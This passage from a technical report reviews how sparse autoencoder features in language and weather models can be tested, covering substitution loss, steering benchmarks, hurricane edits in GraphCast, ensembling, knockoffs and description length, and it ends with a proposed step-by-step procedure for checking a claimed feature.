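More recently, Huang and colleagues explained why some features disappear even when a text is only reworded in the same language. If two features score 0.51 and 0.50 and a TopK SAE has only one of its k places left, a shift of 0.02 can swap them, although the evidence for either has hardly changed. In one GPT-2 SAE, 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 increased the share of inputs with a near tie at the cutoff from 10% to 54%, while changing the dictionary size made little difference. They then trained SAEs so that active features would stay ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changed. This raised the share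 of rare features that stayed active by 8.8 percentage points and barely affected reconstruction. At least part of the problem can therefore be fixed, although a paraphrase is a much milder change than a translation or a new jailbreak.

### Running the network on the reconstruction

In a substitution test, researchers let a language model process text up to the layer with the SAE, replace the activations there with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers continue. They measure the damage by the model's prediction loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A common score compares this loss with the loss after removing the layer's activations altogether, for example by setting them to zero:

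loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2, and the loss with the whole layer set to zero is 12. The score is 9.8/10, or 98%, but the extra loss of 0.2 typically lowers the probability of the correct token by 18%. The score looks high because setting the layer to zero makes the model's predictions so much worse. Gao and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, with models trained on less compute. With their 16-million-entry SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

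Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this kind of damage, because it weights all directions in activation space equally, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose activation vectors have the form (10a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1 at random, and the later layers use only the second number. An SAE that returns (10a, 0) explains 99% of the variance (100/101) but loses the only number the later layers use. An SAE that returns (7a, b) explains only 91% but leaves the later layers' output unchanged.

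The substitution test can miss errors too. It averages over ordinary text, so if the loss rises by 5 units on one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.005. It also uses stored text, so the model predicts each token from the real previous ones. Its mistakes never become part of its later input, whereas they would if it were generating text. The one-step check of the damped oscillator had the same weakness.

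To measure how much the reconstruction loses on unfamiliar inputs, Smith and colleagues trained two linear probes to detect harmful requests, one on the real activations and one on the reconstructions. The probe trained on reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, a drop about 27 times as large. Marks's objection doesn't apply, because the probe could use the whole reconstruction instead of a few features. But this is only a partial substitution test, since the reconstruction went to a probe and not to the rest of the network.

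### Steering language models

Researchers can also change a feature inside a running model and see whether its output changes as the feature's description suggests, which is called steering. Suppose a feature has the direction d and the weight z on some input, and a researcher wants to set the weight to α. The usual method changes the weight in the reconstruction x̂ and then adds back the SAE's error, x − x̂:

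x_new = x̂ + (α − z)d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z)d

The reconstruction cancels out during steering, so the model runs on its own activation plus a multiple of one direction. Successful steering therefore doesn't show whether the model could run on the reconstruction.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using lists of 500 concepts taken from the descriptions of SAE features. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The paper also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. In the table, LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning, and "difference of averages" is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it.

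| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe, so the problem isn't specific to sparse features.

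A direction that detects a concept perfectly can still steer badly. Suppose a concept of strength c and an unrelated property of strength n together give the activation (c + n, n). Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly c, so the direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (c + n + 1, n − 1), which raises c by 2 and also lowers n by 1. The right direction for steering is (1, 0), which raises c without changing n. An SAE detects features with its encoder and steers with separate directions from its dictionary, so this example explains the probe's low score better than the SAE's.

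In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the descriptions were the problem. They instead matched features of Gemma-2-9B to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting. Steering produced text with the intended concept nearly as often as prompting did. Most of the gap with prompting came from poorer fluency or from ignoring the instruction, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

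Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept. A more important difference is that AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could discard concepts without a good match. Their concepts were also simpler, and prompting scored higher on them too. Their results show that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for any particular concept someone needs.

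Wu and colleagues mention an earlier case where SAE features were the best available way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code. Smith and colleagues consider such cases somewhat niche. Successful edits also need to be compared with edits that use random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues found that a partly random SAE did as well as a trained one in their editing test.

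### Editing a hurricane

Researchers can use physics to independently judge an edit to a weather model. GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather six hours ahead and uses each forecast as input for the next. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* applies an SAE with 4,096 features to the middle of this network. One feature is active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclones found, was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

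The researchers then changed this feature's activity by 5%, 10% or 50% in either direction at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Increasing the activity made the storm stronger, with lower pressure at its centre, and decreasing it made the storm weaker. The storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land. Other cyclones responded similarly. Only the 50% increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm, probably because a stronger storm activates the feature more, which would make the next increase larger.

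An edit that only raised the wind speed would break the laws of motion. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure gradient must roughly equal

v²/r + fv

where v is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a constant for the Earth's rotation, about 0.00007 per second at Ida's latitude. At 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a push of 0.0535 m/s². A wind of 55 requires 0.0644, so 10% more wind needs a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. For moderate edits, the forecast wind and pressure stayed in this balance, and the forecasts also roughly conserved mass.

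This is good evidence that the feature affects storms, but weaker evidence that it contains the physics of a hurricane. The researchers acknowledge that the later layers may have restored the balance after the edit. They don't report the effect of adding a random direction or a linear probe's direction at the same places. They also added back the SAE's error, so GraphCast never forecast from the reconstruction alone. Another feature follows the extent of Arctic sea ice, which isn't among GraphCast's inputs, but it could just be tracking the season, and they didn't edit it.

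### Shifting the timing of a wake

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) worked with a network that predicts the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices break off at regular intervals. Such a network can produce the right vortices at the wrong times. To correct the timing, they looked for pairs of SAE features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like cos ωt and sin ωt. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ gives cos(ωt + φ) and sin(ωt + φ), which are the same waves at a different point in their cycle. Multiplying a feature by a positive constant would change the wave's size but not its timing.

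Hu and colleagues tried to shift the flow by eight time steps, about a third of a cycle. Rotating SAE features reduced the squared error by 26.1%. The same procedure reduced it by 16.0% with principal components, a standard set of directions that capture the most variance, and by 4.1% with the raw activations. They tuned and tested all three on the same simulation, but this doesn't explain the SAE's lead, because even its worst setting reduced the error by 21.3%.

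The improvement is still small. Steering reduced the typical error from about 1.15 to 0.99 times the typical size of the target velocity, while predicting zero velocity everywhere would score 1. The target was also the network's own prediction, shifted by eight steps, so the test didn't correct a real timing error. Hu and colleagues call the result a rollout, but their equations decode a stored run of 120 steps, so the edited flow apparently never becomes the input for the next step.

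They conclude that simpler edits can't work in this setting. Fixing the features at constant values increased the squared error by 494%, and multiplying them by tuned factors increased it by 119%. The second figure is odd, because a factor of 1 would have left the features unchanged. Adding a constant had no effect on the error, which suggests that leaving the features unchanged would add almost no error. The 119% therefore probably reflects a poor choice of factors as well as the limits of scaling.

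### Do SAEs fail the way closures do?

The turbulence closure matched the stored stress almost perfectly but made every simulation blow up. AxBench seems to show the same pattern, with SAE features that detect concepts well but steer badly. But many SAE features fail even offline, as soon as the stored data include a new language or a new jailbreak. More varied test data would reveal these failures, whereas the closure stayed accurate offline even on other flows and failed only in simulation.

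The online tests are also less demanding for an SAE than a simulation is for a closure. A simulation depends on the closure's whole output at every step, including its errors. In most steering experiments, the network keeps its own activations and the SAE only supplies a direction to add. The hurricane edits held up over 40 steps of feedback under these easier conditions. For a comparable test, researchers would have to run GraphCast on the SAE's reconstruction alone for all ten days and check whether the storms still form, move and die out as they should.

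## Which checks can be borrowed for sparse features?

Most of the checks that equation discovery uses have a counterpart for SAEs, and researchers have already tried several of them.

| Check | Failure it catches | On an SAE | Tried? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | a score that almost anything passes | randomise part of the SAE, or the network | yes | exposes weak scores, not wrong features |
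| Selection frequency | terms that depend on luck | match features across seeds and samples of text | seeds yes, samples rarely | no error bound, and shared mistakes return every time |
| Varied initial conditions | several laws that fit the same data | find inputs where usual companions appear apart | for testing features, not for training | some features never appear apart |
| Scoring function as well as fit | small errors with large effects | train on the network's output | yes, on small language models | the output can be right for the wrong reasons |
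| Description length | too many or too few terms | choose the dictionary size and L0 that need the fewest bits | on images of digits | the answer depends on the code |
| Data from a known law | a search that fits without recovering the law | make artificial activations from known features | yes | real features may be different |
| Running the equation forward | errors that build up | run the network on the reconstruction | yes, mostly one step at a time | averages hide rare damage |
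| Units, conservation laws, derivation | laws that contradict theory | no general counterpart | no | no theory of what a network should contain |

### Counting how often a feature returns

In a SINDy library, x³ is the same term in every refit, so we can count how often the regression keeps it. Features from different SAEs have to be matched before we can count how often they recur, so the count also depends on the matching rule.

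Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on false selections, q²/((2π − 1)p) for q terms chosen from p candidates with a cutoff of π, doesn't work for SAEs. An SAE's only candidates are the features in the dictionary it has just learned, and it keeps all of them. With 16,384 features, q and p are both 16,384, and for π = 0.95 the bound is 18,204 false features, more than the dictionary holds. Counting every possible direction as a candidate doesn't help, because p becomes infinite and the bound becomes zero.

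Most trials have changed only the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same activations in the same order, so their reappearance rates measure how much a feature depends on the starting point, but are little evidence of how much it depends on the sample of text. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, considered redrawing the data for each run, as Ensemble-SINDy does, but found it impractical with millions or billions of activation vectors.

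Gadgil and colleagues instead combined eight SAEs with different seeds by averaging their reconstructions. They also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. They compared both methods with a single SAE that had as many features as all eight combined. On Gemma-2-2B, explained variance was 0.948 for the large SAE, 0.974 for averaging and 0.995 for boosting. On Pythia-160M, averaging did worse than the large SAE, with 0.929 against 0.987.

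Neither method is a vote. The average of two reconstructions is

½D₁z₁ + ½D₂z₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the dictionaries and z₁ and z₂ the codes. This is simply one larger dictionary with every weight halved. Ensemble-SINDy deletes the terms that few fits contain, whereas an SAE ensemble keeps everything, including features that only one run found.

The ensembles also scored much higher on stability, at 0.633 for averaging and 0.583 for boosting, against 0.268 for the large SAE. But the score uses each feature's best match anywhere in four other ensembles, which for averaging means 32 other SAEs. A feature that appeared in only 10% of runs, independently each time, would have a 97% chance of a match in at least one of those 32, even though it would fail any reasonable test of selection frequency.

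Gerasimov and colleagues used a method closer to a vote: they pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, while an SAE built from the least common features did much worse. However, longer training moved some of the features back towards less repeatable directions, so those directions must help with reconstruction. Voting can also remove directions that capture real structure, for example when each run describes the same plane with different directions.

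### When the candidates are fixed

After training, the dictionary is a fixed list, so it becomes possible to control errors on the narrower question of which features carry information about a given label. Enkhbayar (2025) tried this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* using knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the correlations among the real ones but add no information about the label.

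Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M and made a knockoff of each. A sparse regression then used all 1,024 variables to predict whether a film review was positive. For each feature, let W be the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature is irrelevant, it and its knockoff are equally likely to win, so the number of knockoffs that win by some margin t estimates how many irrelevant features also win by t. The method picks the smallest t for which

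(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The knockoff filter selected 129 features. At most 11 knockoffs can have won by the same margin, since the filter adds one to their count before dividing by 129, and 12/129 is below the 0.1 limit while 13/129 is above it.

The guarantee that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features are false holds only if the features' joint distribution is modeled correctly. Enkhbayar modeled it as Gaussian (bell-shaped), but the entries of an SAE's code are never negative and are often exactly zero. For example, one of the strongest selected features was active on only 5% of inputs. The 10% figure is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy is unknown.

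A feature can miss the threshold for lack of data, so the test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about three quarters of the examined features carry no information about sentiment. Irrelevant features should have a negative W about half the time, and the method relies on this, so the paper is wrong to call features with a strongly negative W "actively misleading". The question in the paper's title is also broader than the test. A selected feature helps to predict sentiment when the other features are known, but the network may not use it, and another SAE may not contain it.

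### Inputs that separate features

The oscillator's true law became identifiable when the data included a second radius. For an SAE, the equivalent is text in which two features that usually occur together appear separately. Suppose again that two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If every input contains both at equal strength, many pairs of directions fit perfectly. Once some inputs contain only the first feature and others only the second, the true pair can represent each of these inputs with a single active direction. Any other pair needs two active directions for at least one of these inputs or leaves an error, so sparsity favours the true pair.

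According to the theorem on stable SAEs by Nelson and colleagues, for each feature, some pair of inputs must share that feature and no other. A researcher who suspects that a "legal text" feature is partly a "formal English" feature could collect informal arguments about law and formal letters about gardening. Similarly, when data for SINDy are expensive, Li and colleagues recommend many short runs spread over different states instead of a few long ones.

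The tests on translations, paraphrases and new jailbreaks were partial trials of this idea. They changed the inputs only after training, so they could expose a bad feature but not prevent it. Adding contrasting inputs to the training text might prevent it, but a few examples among billions of tokens would hardly change the loss. Those examples would need extra weight, and somebody would have to guess in advance which features to separate.

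Some features never occur in text without another, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Researchers can still separate the two inside the network, as Chanin and colleagues did when they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature.

### Training on the network's output

Jakhar and colleagues fixed their turbulence closure by scoring it on energy transfer as well as the stress. An ordinary SAE has the same weakness as the original closure, because its loss doesn't depend on what later layers use.

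Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

Here y is the network's prediction for the next token, ŷ is its prediction when it runs on the SAE's output, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The network stays frozen. An SAE trained this way, called end-to-end, isn't rewarded for using features to represent anything that doesn't affect the prediction.

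In GPT-2, the end-to-end SAE needed far fewer active features to preserve the network's predictions equally well. The table compares three SAEs from the same layer. Without an SAE, the network's loss was 3.139.

| Training | L0 | Features in use | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

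But the purely end-to-end SAE changed how the network reached its predictions. The activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, and training with two different seeds produced quite different features. This can happen when different directions have the same effect on the output. For example, if later layers use only the second number in a two-number activation vector, the directions (0, 1), (3, 1) and (−5, 1) are interchangeable. Training on the output alone removes one kind of error but introduces a new ambiguity, because it provides no basis for choosing among these directions.

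Braun and colleagues propose the third SAE in the table as a remedy. Its loss also includes the squared error in the activations of all later layers. This made its features about as repeatable as those of ordinary SAEs and brought the later activations close to those from an ordinary SAE, but L0 rose modestly. Automatic interpretation scores were no worse. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, though giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably close the performance gap.

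This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use many features to represent things that matter little to the network's predictions, but it isn't evidence that the remaining features are the true ones. Also, a low substitution loss is no longer an independent check on an SAE that was trained to minimise it.

### Description length

Selecting for low reconstruction error usually favours a higher L0, and selecting for sparsity alone favours an enormous dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing both L0 and dictionary size by minimising description length in bits. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied the same idea before SAEs, to the number of active terms and the size of the dictionary in classical sparse coding.

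To send one activation vector to somebody who already has the dictionary, it is enough to name each active feature and give its strength. With D features in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, this takes about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, at 7 bits per strength, this comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE slightly, because it explains only 93% of the variance.

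The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its code length as 13,993 bits per input, but the correct figure is 2,006 bits, with 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999, to name the entry and 7 for the strength. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. The SAE's code is still shorter, but by much less. The better argument against the giant dictionary is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary itself. The SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens, while the giant dictionary needs a new entry of 5,376 bits for almost every new text.

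Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. They fixed the reconstruction error, trained SAEs of different sizes and sparsities that reached it, and calculated the length of each code. The SAE with the shortest code had features that looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Denser SAEs had learned small fragments, and sparser ones had learned something close to whole digits. This is encouraging because the strokes were chosen by bit count rather than by a person's preference. But the method requires training many SAEs, and digits are much simpler than the activations of a language model.

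Description length can prevent some unnecessary combinations. Suppose that 20% of inputs contain something blue and 20% contain a square, independently of each other. A yes-or-no message that is "yes" with probability p takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. Separate features for "blue" and "square" need 2 × H(0.20), or 1.44 bits. A dictionary with "blue only", "square only" and "blue square" has a lower L0, 0.36 instead of 0.40, but needs 1.51 bits. Here the bit count favours the simpler features and L0 doesn't. If blue squares made up 15% of inputs instead of 4%, the combined dictionary would need only 1.18 bits and would win on both counts.

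In the case of absorption, the same calculation favors the wrong dictionary. In the earlier example, 20% of inputs contained "starts with S" alone and 5% contained it together with "short". The correct dictionary needs H(0.25) + H(0.05), or 1.10 bits, while the absorbing one needs H(0.20) + H(0.05), or 1.01. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, which sends the "short" message only when "starts with S" is active. The correct dictionary then needs only H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20), or 0.99 bits. However, the absorbing dictionary would also need 0.99 bits under a code that used the fact that its two features never occur together. The two dictionaries contain the same information, so which one has the shorter description depends on which code the researcher allows.

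### Artificial data with known features

PySR's developers can test it on formulas they already know. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the equivalent for SAEs, with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Some features tend to occur together, a few are common and most are rare, and about 34 are active on an average input. The standard test uses an SAE with only 4,096 features, on the assumption that real networks also contain more features than any SAE trained on them.

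No SAE design recovered the features fully. The best, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when its features were active. Logistic regression on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The regression should do better because, unlike the SAE, it had labelled examples, but its result shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

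Explained variance doesn't always put SAE designs in the right order, although Korznikov and colleagues had found that it did for four designs on this benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose one feature at a time and subtract it before choosing the next. These had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor explained variance. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, matching pursuit explained even more variance and recovered the features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit, much as a long formula fits noise.

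Researchers can also use artificial data to check the tests themselves. Chanin found that scores from some settings of Spurious Correlation Removal correlate negatively with the true quality of an SAE. On a real language model, this score often fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several common tests, the highest-scoring design was different for each seed.

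If an SAE design fails on artificial data, that is strong evidence against it, because these data are exactly the sparse sums of directions that SAEs assume. Success is weaker evidence that the design works on real networks, because nobody knows how many features a real network has or how they are correlated, and some features may not be single directions.

### What physics has and networks lack

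The activations of a language model have no units, so researchers cannot reject a feature for mixing them, as they would reject a formula that adds a length to a speed. No known quantity has to stay constant from one layer to the next, as energy does in a closed system. Researchers also cannot derive a feature from theory, because no theory predicts which features a network should learn. The hurricane experiment is a partial exception, but its physical checks tested the edited forecast rather than the feature.

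The network's weights may eventually fill part of this role, since they are the exact equations of the system. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights, rather than the activations, into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need only a few components, and each component should be as simple as possible. The first requirement is a little like a conservation law, because no part of the weights can be left out. Their method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, with small errors, but they haven't yet scaled it to realistic ones.

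Researchers who study networks can also do experiments that physicists seldom can. They can change one number in one layer, leave everything else as it was, and run the same input again, whereas nobody can double the mass of Jupiter or rerun the hare and lynx populations of 1900 with fewer lynx. They can read every activation without measurement noise, so there need be no hidden variable like the water level in the upper tank. They can also undo the change and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

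This makes up for much of the missing theory, because researchers can directly test causal claims about a feature. But an edit can push the network into a state that no real input produces, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Small edits and comparisons with random directions of the same size only partly solve this problem.

### A procedure for one claimed feature

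The following procedure is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It checks a claim that a feature stands for something and that the network uses it. The example is a feature described as "text in French". The steps that take less work come first, so that a weak claim can be rejected before anyone retrains an SAE. A claim that fails a later step may only need to be narrowed. For example, an edit that works is still useful even if no other SAE contains the feature.

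1. **Write down the predictions.** State which inputs should activate the feature, which shouldn't, and what should change when its weight goes up or down. It counts against the claim if no result could contradict the description.

2. **Separate the feature from its usual companions.** Try French without accents, French about Japan, and English full of French names. It counts against the claim if the feature is silent on the unaccented French or active on the English.

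3. **Run the null baselines.** Repeat the same test with an SAE whose encoder is random and with an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the network. It counts against the claim if either contains a feature that detects French about as well.

4. **Edit the feature.** Raise and lower its weight by small amounts on new inputs, and make edits of the same size in random directions. It counts against the claim if the network's output doesn't move towards or away from French, or if random edits do the same.

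5. **Run the network on the reconstruction.** Let it continue French texts using only the SAE's output, then remove the feature and repeat. It counts against the claim if the network loses its French before the feature is gone, because the SAE has then left out something the network needs. It also counts against the claim if removing the feature changes nothing.

6. **Retrain the SAE.** Use several seeds, samples of text and dictionary sizes, and compare both the directions and the inputs that activate them. It counts against the claim if most runs have no match, or if the feature regularly splits into parts that behave differently.

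7. **Plant a known case.** Add two artificial directions to the stored activations, make them as frequent as the claimed feature and as closely linked as "French" and its most common companion, and train again. It counts against the claim if the SAE merges the two, because it could then have merged the real pair in the same way.
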